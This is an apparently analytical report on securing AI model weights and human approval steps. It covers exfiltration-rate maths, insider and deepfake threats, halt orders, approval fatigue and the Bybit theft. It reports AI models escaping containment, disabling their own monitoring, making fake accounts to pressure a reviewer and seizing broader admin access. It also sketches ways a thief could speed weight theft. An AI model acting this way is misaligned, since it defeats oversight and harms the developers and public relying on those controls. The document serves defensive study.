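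The time a thief needs to copy model weights is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second. Copying them takes 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. If the security team has a 5% chance of noticing the transfer in any given hour, the chance that it finishes unnoticed is 0.95^56, or about 6%.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance that nobody notices |
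|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 97% |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 75% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 6% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | Practically zero |

These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same whoever the thief appears to be. An attacker who has fooled the face reader, the help desk and the second approver still needs 2.3 days to copy all the weights. The limit also strengthens two-party control. If each approval lasts two hours, the thief can copy at most 72 gigabytes per approval, less than 4% of the weights, and would need 28 approvals to copy them all.

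The calculation is too favourable to the defender. A thief can compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. If that made them four times smaller, the copy would take 14 hours, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 6% to 49%. A thief with ten accounts could also copy ten times as fast if the limit applied to each account instead of the whole environment. And a company that serves customers must let the model's answers out. Sending 100,000 people 200 bytes of text a second each takes 20 megabytes a second, twice the limit in the example. The company would therefore need a separate channel for answers, with its own checks that they contain only text.

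The data limits still depend on verifying identity, because engineers sometimes have to move weights legitimately, for example to a new data centre, and somebody must be able to raise the limit for them. An attacker who persuades that person by phone no longer has to wait 2.3 days. In May 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as unfinished work, and called the data limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits also had the benefit of forcing Anthropic to learn how data was leaving its systems.

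### Whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect model weights against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It reasoned that a stolen copy of a model at this level would not make those state programmes and groups much more dangerous.

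"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Everyone entitled to use the two-party system therefore falls outside the standard, although the system still constrains them. An impostor who got a job with a morphed passport would also fall outside it once the employer let them request the weights. According to the change log, the exclusion was narrower until 14 May 2025, covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

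The definition led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard. Anthropic runs its models partly on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a critic pointed out that many people at those companies can walk up to the machines or log in to them. The standard requires Anthropic to protect the weights against these people unless they count as sophisticated insiders, in which case it doesn't cover a large group of people who don't work for Anthropic. The critic doubted that Anthropic was protecting the weights against them.

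An Anthropic staff member replied that they had taken the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the definition was worded more broadly. On that reading, the standard covers a data-centre technician without that authorisation. The staff member believed the protections held against such people, but said the judgement was not theirs to make.

Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, whose hardware gives Amazon's staff no way to read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of breaking into machines, and that a moderately skilled team with free access to a running rack could probably extract the weights.

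The review is good evidence that an Amazon administrator can't read the weights by misusing an account, but much weaker evidence that a team with tools and several hours alone with the hardware couldn't. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access. Outsiders therefore know what the partners must do, but not how well the controls work, and the argument ended without agreement.

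### RAND's levels and the policy that replaced ASL-3

The usual standard for judging the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
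| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Based on its stated scope, ASL-3 is close to level 3 against outside criminals and below it against insiders. Attackers at level 3 and above can afford a forged identity, judging by what travellers have paid for morphed passports.

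Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the structure that had produced ASL-3. The version that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

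The company plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, but its recommendations go further. It thinks developers will probably need security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It does not commit to reaching that level alone.

A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that even level 4 is too low for models that greatly speed up research. The weights of such models would be among the most valuable secrets in the world, so a state would make stealing them a top priority, and level 4 protects only against routine operations.

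For models that automate research, Anthropic also recommends controls that restrict every insider, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. These would close the gap in ASL-3 and help against impostors, because someone who cloned the chief executive's voice couldn't use it to override a control that the chief executive can't override. The Arup fraud worked because someone who looked like the finance chief could order payments.

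Anthropic publishes its nearer-term goals in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), and describes them as "not hard commitments". One is to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. Such a search could catch an impostor who logs in successfully but then behaves unlike the real employee. According to the roadmap, the company had also begun two "moonshot" security research projects by April.

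Anthropic reasonably removes some details of its current protections from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but this means outsiders cannot check whether two-party control still works as it did in May 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the new reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also warns that other developers may use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

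OpenAI and Google have published less about individual controls. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that staff accounts use Microsoft's Entra ID, a login service that can require extra verification when a login looks risky. OpenAI gives each research job only the permissions it needs. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from level 2 for models that could significantly help with mass-casualty weapons to level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

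### Data-centre doors and administrator accounts

A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless unless the thief also has the key, but the machines must decrypt the weights to run the model, so controlling who can enter the machine room still matters.

Operators commonly use biometrics at that door. Microsoft says that visitors to its data centres must pass two-factor authentication with biometrics before going further into the building, and can then enter only the areas approved for them. Google lists biometric identification among its data centre security measures, alongside cameras, metal detectors and vehicle barriers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started scanning employees' fingerprints at the entrance to some areas of its offices, as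 it tightened security more widely against foreign spying.

Biometrics are better suited to a door than to a web page, because the operator owns the sensor and someone who holds a moulded finger to it in front of a guard risks arrest. Security also depends heavily on whether the visitor presents a badge. At an FMR of 0.01%, a badge that identifies which template to check cuts a random stranger's chance of getting into a site with 1,000 staff from 9.5% to 0.01%. The badge should authenticate with a secret key, as a hardware key does, because an intruder can copy a simpler card.

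Badges and readers don't help when staff admit people as visitors. On the morning of a visit, an attacker could phone the site in a manager's cloned voice and have a contractor added to the visitor list to repair a cooling unit. The guard would then find the contractor's name on the list and a matching identity card, which may also be forged. Escorting every visitor throughout the visit is a better defence than checking identity cards more closely.

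Cloud administrator accounts can be more powerful than a pass to the machine room. An administrator may be able to change who can read the weights, switch off logs or raise the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic protects its digital access with sessions that time out, roles that carry as few permissions as possible, and hardware keys, which a forged face cannot bypass.

The weak points are the ways around the normal login. Microsoft advises Entra customers to keep two emergency administrator accounts in case that login fails, and anyone who can open the safe holding their credentials has the same power as the administrators. A developer that loses those accounts too has to ask its cloud provider to restore access. The provider's staff must then decide whether the caller really represents the developer, probably without ever having met anyone who works there. The developer's own keys can't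 protect this step, but the developer can agree with the provider in advance that the provider will accept such requests only in person, from named people.

### Orders to stop a model

The people who control the computers must also be able to stop them, and stopping a training run can take hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot, which led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and two and a half hours passed before anyone ended the run by hand.

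OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. A central system called Control Room tracks the model jobs on OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output stops 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, so an attacker can't keep a model running by disabling Control Room.

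The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to order a halt. In September nearly all of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, so a faster switch helps only if that person can and does use it. It is not clear who at OpenAI may order a halt, who may lift one, or how the system checks that the order comes from them. These details matter because an attacker could use a cloned voice to order a halt or to lift one.

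If a false order stops a run that uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour's halt wastes $200,000. Staff would also learn to hesitate after repeated hoaxes, but the company can resume the run afterwards. A false order to continue could do far more damage. After an alert, the person on duty might get a call in the voice of the head of safety, who explains that the alarm is a known fault and that the team is already looking into it. If the model really is escaping, each minute of delay gives it more time to spread.

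Halting a run should be easier than resuming it. Anyone on duty should be able to halt a run alone with minimal authentication, but resuming it should require signatures from two people with hardware keys. NIST's rules for lost login devices follow the same principle.

Some halts are company decisions rather than switches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act and overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary rules for severe risks. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that under the Preparedness Framework the company will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical risk level until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Imitating an executive would do little to change such a decision, since many people discuss it over days and several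 of them know each other well.

Orders from outside the company would be harder to verify. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) noted in August that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If a law let officials order a developer to stop, staff might have to act within minutes on a call from an official they had never spoken to, and an impostor could make the same call. Officials and developers would have to exchange signing keys before the first emergency. Otherwise, staff could check an order only by calling the agency back on a number from a directory.

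### Customers who rent computers or ask for restricted models

A developer also has to decide which outsiders may use its most capable models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic grants such exemptions to organisations it already has a relationship with. It checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, and it continues to monitor it afterwards. A forged face or document would help an impostor little, because they would also need an organisation with a history.

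Checks on individuals and small companies are easier to deceive. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify their identity with a government identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through its API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, but someone with a supply of forgeries good enough to pass the document check could get around that limit. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme requires hardware-backed passkeys, which stop a thief from taking over a member's account but don't prevent someone from joining under a false identity.

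In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would apply to customers who might rent computers to train a dangerous model of their own, without stealing anyone's weights.

A deepfake is not much use for renting 10,000 chips, which cost about $14.6 million a month at $2 an hour each. A customer who can pay that can also set up a company with genuine papers and a genuine director, who can pass a face check without a deepfake. The cloud provider learns more from checking who owns the company, where the money comes from and what the chips are doing. A forged identity is more useful to an individual who wants a restricted model for a few hours and can offer only a credit card and a photograph of an identity document.

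### Which controls a forgery defeats

The table applies the evidence on faces, voices and documents to the controls described above. The verdicts are inferences from published experiments, incidents and test results, not from attacks on any developer's systems. "Fails" means a good forgery would probably be enough by itself to defeat the control, and "weakened" means the attacker would still need something else.

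| Control | What it trusts | What a forged face, voice or document does | Verdict | Replacement or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or administrator login with a hardware key | A secret key | Nothing | Unaffected | Keep it, and move to post-quantum keys |
| Resetting a lost login by phone or video | An agent's ear or eye | Gets the impostor a new login | Fails | Spare keys, or a new key issued in person |
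| Two-party control over weights | A key and a second person's judgement | Can win over the requester or the approver | Weakened | Approver checks the reason separately and signs with a key |
| Limit on outgoing data | The amount of traffic | Nothing | Unaffected | Two signatures to raise the limit |
| Decoy weights | The fact that nobody should open them | Nothing | Unaffected | Keep them |
| Biometric door with a badge | The sensor and the badge | Can pass the sensor, but not without a badge | Weakened | Badge with a secret key, a guard and escorts for visitors |
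| Hiring by video call | A document photograph and a face on a screen | Gets an impostor hired | Fails | Identity check in person before granting access |
| Automatic halt after an alert | Monitoring signals | Nothing | Unaffected | Regular tests, since one failed in September |
| Spoken order to halt or resume | A familiar voice | Can stop a run or keep a dangerous one going | Fails | Anyone on duty may stop a run, and two signatures restart it |
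| Remote identity check on a customer | A document and a selfie | Can pass, depending on the supplier | Weakened | Check the organisation and monitor its use |

The table leaves out attacks without an impostor, which may be the larger danger. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Decoy weights and limits on outgoing data also help against these attacks, because neither depends on how the intruder got in.

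The three controls marked "fails" are also among the cheapest to repair. In each, someone makes a decision based on a voice or a picture, and the repair is a rule that they must wait for another form of verification. A second hardware key for each of 50 engineers costs a few thousand dollars in total. Flying in the few people a year who will have access to the weights costs more, but little compared with their salaries.

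The harder problem is that many of the repairs rely on signatures. If the suspected weakness in P-256 proves practical to exploit, an attacker could use it to forge the login, the second approval, the order to resume a run and the request to raise the data limit. A developer can reduce that risk by storing the data limit in equipment that staff can change only on site, with two people present.

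## Human approval steps

A second signature on a request to copy model weights protects the weights only if the signer understood the request. Relying on an approval means assuming four things: the right person approved, they saw the true request, they meant to approve it, and they judged it independently of whoever wanted it approved.

| Claim | What a hardware key adds | What an attacker can still do |
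|---|---|---|
| The right person approved | Strong proof, because only that person's key can make the signature | Get a key issued in that person's name |
| They saw the true request | Nothing, unless the device itself shows the request | Falsify the screen or the supporting documents |
| They meant to approve it | A touch for each signature | Wear the person down with requests |
| They judged it independently | Nothing | Pose as a colleague who vouches for it, or offer a persuasive reason |

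An attacker who can't forge the signature has good reason to manipulate what the approver sees and whom the approver trusts. Generative models can help by fabricating a consistent invoice, contract and week of emails, imitating the voice of a colleague who claims to have checked everything, and writing a justification for the request that fits the approver's current project.

The requester may also be a model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a model in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI reported in October that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

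### Approvals that nobody meant

Many services send a login request to the user's phone. In one version, the login page and the phone each showed a code, and the user had to compare the two before pressing a button. NIST no longer accepts this method. An attacker can trigger one request after another until the user approves one to stop the interruptions, and a tired user presses the button without comparing the codes. If a user has a 2% chance of approving each unwanted request, an attacker who sends 50 has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

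Temoshok and colleagues now require the user to carry the code from one device to the other, for example by typing it. A user who didn't start the login has either no code or nowhere to type it, so a careless tap can't approve the login. Choosing the right code from a short list doesn't meet the requirement, because the user may guess. A random tap on a list of three codes is right a third of the time, while a random guess at a six-digit code, the shortest NIST allows, is right one time in a million. NIST also recommends limiting how many requests a service sends to the phone after the last successful login. In the example, a limit of five would cut the attacker's chance from 64% to about 10%.

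A login demonstrates what NIST calls authentication intent if the user has to respond explicitly to every request. The device itself must establish this intent. Pressing a button on a key qualifies, as does reinserting the key or entering its PIN again. A face scan may not qualify, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. In such cases, Temoshok and colleagues require a separate action, such as a tap.

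An employee can intend to log in without intending to approve a particular action. One touch can open a session in which they approve 30 requests. Even if each approval needs its own touch, the movement is the same for a harmless request and a dangerous one.

### How carefully people read requests

The best measurements come from people who supervise AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code. Agents often ask the user's permission before taking a step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little.

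Anthropic paid for a controlled test in which 1,053 professional testers worked through permission prompts in a coding study without knowing what it measured. Partway through each session, the test replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

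An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for a feature it had just turned on by default, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own code. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems manually.

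A clearer prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Seven of the 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

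| How permission worked | People | Excessive requests approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asked about every action | 34 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 44 | 46% | 54% |
| Participants set standing rules in advance | 35 | 67% | 40% |

The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. Assignment to groups was not fully random, since Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. Some approvals were reasonable. In the group that the assistant asked about everything, 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is helpful even if nobody requested it. But 35% let it read private messages, and participants in all three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

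*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures illustrate how. Suppose a person reviews 100 requests, one of which is dangerous. People refuse about 5% of dangerous requests after the fiftieth review. Even if they refuse 17% before that, the reviewer has at most an 11% chance of catching the dangerous request. Now suppose a filter that recognises 89% of dangerous requests passes only ten requests to the reviewer, who is still fresh. The chance rises to about 15%, which is still poor. Reviewers in the same paper also agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, so fatigue isn't the only problem.

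Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented but only 3% of single permission requests. A user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, but they have probably read it. A developer should therefore ask people for approval rarely, and about something large enough to be worth reading.

Reviewers also lose their independence in less obvious ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research showing that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own. An agent's user also wants the task finished, despite being responsible for stopping it. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and adding deliberate friction at important points. For two-party control over weights, the same reasoning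 suggests choosing an approver who gains nothing from the request, and hiding any earlier approval until that person has decided.

### Bybit, where the screen was false

Careful reading doesn't protect approvers if the screen shows them false transaction details. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.5 billion from a wallet that required several people's signatures. *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Bybit said that day that the attack had "masked the signing interface" and altered the code controlling the wallet (Mondo Visione, *Bybit Incident Update*, 2025).

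Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) explain in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that Bybit's executives saw a transfer, but their signatures replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' own. Bybit's audit found that the attackers had broken into Safe, which provides the free wallet software that Bybit used for these approvals. The FBI blamed hackers backed by North Korea.

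The right people approved the transaction with genuine keys, and they meant to approve a transfer. Their three signatures gave almost no protection because all three people depended on software from the same provider. The signers also had a separate display on their hardware device, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they approved the transaction without checking its full details there. So a separate display helps only if it describes the request in terms people can understand and they read it.

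Coding agents have a milder form of the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

The Binance theft of October 2026 may show the same gap in an automated system. Binance reported no evidence that private keys had leaked, according to Syed and colleagues, who stress that this account is preliminary. If no keys leaked, the attackers may have used a program that had permission to request signatures, and the signatures on the transfers may have been genuine.

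### Why a second approver may add little

Suppose an attacker deceives each of two approvers with probability p. If their failures are independent, the attacker deceives both with probability p². If not, the chance is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two people's failures. It is 0 if one person's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p). Multiplying this by r gives the covariance, the amount by which the probability of a joint failure exceeds p².

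| Correlation (r) | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 8.2% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

If an attacker has a 10% chance (p) of deceiving each approver, adding an independent second approver cuts the chance of deceiving both to 1%. If the correlation (r) between the approvers' errors is 0.8, that chance is 8.2%, so the second approver stops fewer than one in five of the attacks that deceived the first. Even a modest correlation greatly weakens the protection when each approver is hard to deceive. With p at 2%, raising r from 0 to 0.2 makes it about 11 times as likely that both approvers will be deceived.

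Bybit already had three approvers, but a third approver hardly helps if all of them can fail for the same reason. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of failure, with 8 percentage points coming from a corrupted screen that deceives everyone who uses it and the rest from separate mistakes. Two approvers then fail together 8.04% of the time, and three 8.00%.

Shared software can make approvers fail together. Syed and colleagues point out that a group of signers can all endorse the same malicious request if they trust one compromised approval service. The same forged document or phone call from a false executive can also deceive two approvers, and a manager they both fear can pressure them. The second may sign because the first has, and the false colleagues on the Arup call were an extreme case of this.

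An independent approver adds little if they are careless. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' failures were almost uncorrelated with the automated check's (r of about 0.09), but the testers missed so much that they added almost nothing to the check.

### Code review

Code review matters for oversight because software enforces most of the other controls. When an engineer proposes a change, a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. As described earlier, Anthropic's engineers sign their changes, and critical parts of the code have designated teams and extra reviews. In 2023, Anthropic said it was adopting two published standards for secure software development, which together give each deployed system a chain of custody back to the company that built it.

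The signature identifies the engineer who submitted the change. If the review tool also ties each approval to one exact version, and cancels it when anybody edits a line, it is clear what the reviewer approved. In that respect code review is safer than the approval at Bybit, because the reviewer reads the code itself and not a description of it. But the signature doesn't show whether the engineer or an agent wrote the code, or whether the engineer read it before signing.

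The amount of code is a bigger difficulty. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check propose about 25% more changes. At that rate, a reviewer who used to receive 20 changes a day would receive 25 and would give each one less attention.

A model can do some of this work. Anthropic runs its automated check on all internal use of Claude Code and describes three actions the check stopped. In one, an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. A tired colleague who saw "billing access" in the request might well have approved it. In another, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after its upload to an internal drive failed.

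Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check by planting attacks in records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate on ordinary work should be lower.

These results support using a model to review routine changes and having people review the sensitive ones. But a model reviewing its own code may miss the flaws it introduced, which would make r high. A reviewing model from another developer would probably be more independent.

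Changes to access rules, logs and monitoring need a human reviewer and a separate permission. Syed and colleagues apply this principle in a cryptocurrency wallet design where the credentials that approve ordinary withdrawals can't approve a change to who controls the wallet, even if that change moves no money. An AI developer could likewise ensure that permission to run an experiment never includes permission to alter the software that monitors it.

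### Signing the exact action

European payment law already ties approvals to their content. According to Syed and colleagues, the technical standards under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, require a payment's authentication code to be specific to the amount and the payee, so that changing either one invalidates the code. This is called dynamic linking.

An ordinary login doesn't link the employee's approval to a specific action, because the hardware key signs the site's name and a random challenge but not what the employee does next. To approve copying model weights, the approver could instead sign a short statement that names the model, the amount of data, the destination, the requester and when permission expires. If an attacker later changed the destination, the signature would no longer be valid.

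Syed and colleagues propose a fuller version for cryptocurrency exchanges, which works in four steps:

1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, currency and network to an independent service, which signs a record of them.
2. The exchange's ordinary servers propose a transaction, but they can't create or change the signed record.
3. Independent checkers work out for themselves what the proposed transaction would do, compare every effect with the record, and hold anything they can't interpret.
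4. Before anyone signs, another service marks the record as used and deducts the amount from a fixed spending budget.

Syed and colleagues' prototype rejected all 1,200 bad requests in the test and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When they deliberately compromised the service that records customers' wishes, malicious requests passed, but the budget still limited the total. The prototype used invented records and had no real customers, signing hardware or blockchain. The test therefore supports the design's logic but doesn't show how well it would work in operation.

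The compromised-service test also shows that an attacker would next try to deceive the person who confirms the request, since that defeats every check except the budget. That person should therefore read and sign the statement on a separate device whose software neither the requester nor the requester's computer can alter. The statement's wording matters as much as the device, because an approver can question "Copy all weights of this model to the Ohio data centre before 6 pm" but not a string of letters and digits.

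A truthful statement can still come with a false reason. Approvers can guard against this by checking different facts through different channels. One could call the data-centre team, using a number from the staff directory, to ask whether it is expecting the weights. The other could ask the project's manager in person why the team needs them there. An attacker would then have to prepare two deceptions for people the approvers choose, which should lower both p and r.

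### Delays, limits and records

A waiting period gives other people time to notice a bad approval before it takes effect. At Bybit, Zhou got a call from the finance chief 30 minutes after approving the transaction, and by then the money was gone. But a delay alone would not have exposed the fraud, because the balances would have looked normal until the transaction ran. Somebody would have had to inspect the waiting transaction with software from a different supplier. A hold on a request to copy weights likewise needs a named person to examine the request before the hold ends.

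A spending budget that resets every hour still lets losses add up over many hours, and a daily allowance for outgoing data has the same weakness. An allowance of 2% of the weights per day would let a thief take all of them in 50 days unless someone also monitors the running total.

Making an action reversible reduces the need for careful approval. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup and withdraw access granted by mistake, but it can't recall a copy of its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how major agent platforms already use this difference by having agents pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Other measures include flagging irreversible steps and letting the reviewer modify a proposed action as well as accept or refuse it.

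Records of decisions help investigators afterwards and let an employer measure how often its approvers accept false requests. Anthropic's method of planting a false request would also work for this measurement. If a security team sent 50 harmless test requests over a year and approvers accepted five, the acceptance rate p would be about 10%, though with so few tests the true figure could be from 3% to 22%. Sending the same false request to both members of a pair would show how often they fail together.

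| Measure | What it protects against | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Signature tied to one exact action | Changes after approval | Seconds, but every change needs a new approval |
| Separate trusted display | A false screen | A minute or so to read the statement |
| Different checks through different channels | Two approvers who share a source | Minutes to hours, depending on who answers |
| Waiting period with an examiner | Haste, and deceptions that come apart later | Hours or days |
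| Reversible actions | Harm from any mistaken approval | Little for staff, but engineers have to build it |
| Records and planted tests | Not knowing how often approvers fail | A few minutes per test |

The extra work is manageable if the strict measures apply to few requests. Suppose staff make 400 requests a month, 20 of them irreversible. If two approvers spend ten minutes each on every request, the total is 133 hours. If they spend half an hour each on the 20 irreversible requests and one person spends five minutes on each of the others, the total is about 52 hours, and the irreversible requests get three times as much review time.

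A waiting period causes almost no disruption when staff can plan ahead. A team moving weights to a new data centre knows about the move weeks in advance and can file the request a day early. But a 24-hour hold on resuming a halted training run would cost $4.8 million at the earlier example's $200,000 an hour, and managers would soon find a way around it. Getting signatures from two people who have separately asked the monitoring team what caused the alert would take perhaps an hour.

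A developer should also decide beforehand what replaces the delay in an emergency, such as a third approver who must be in the building.
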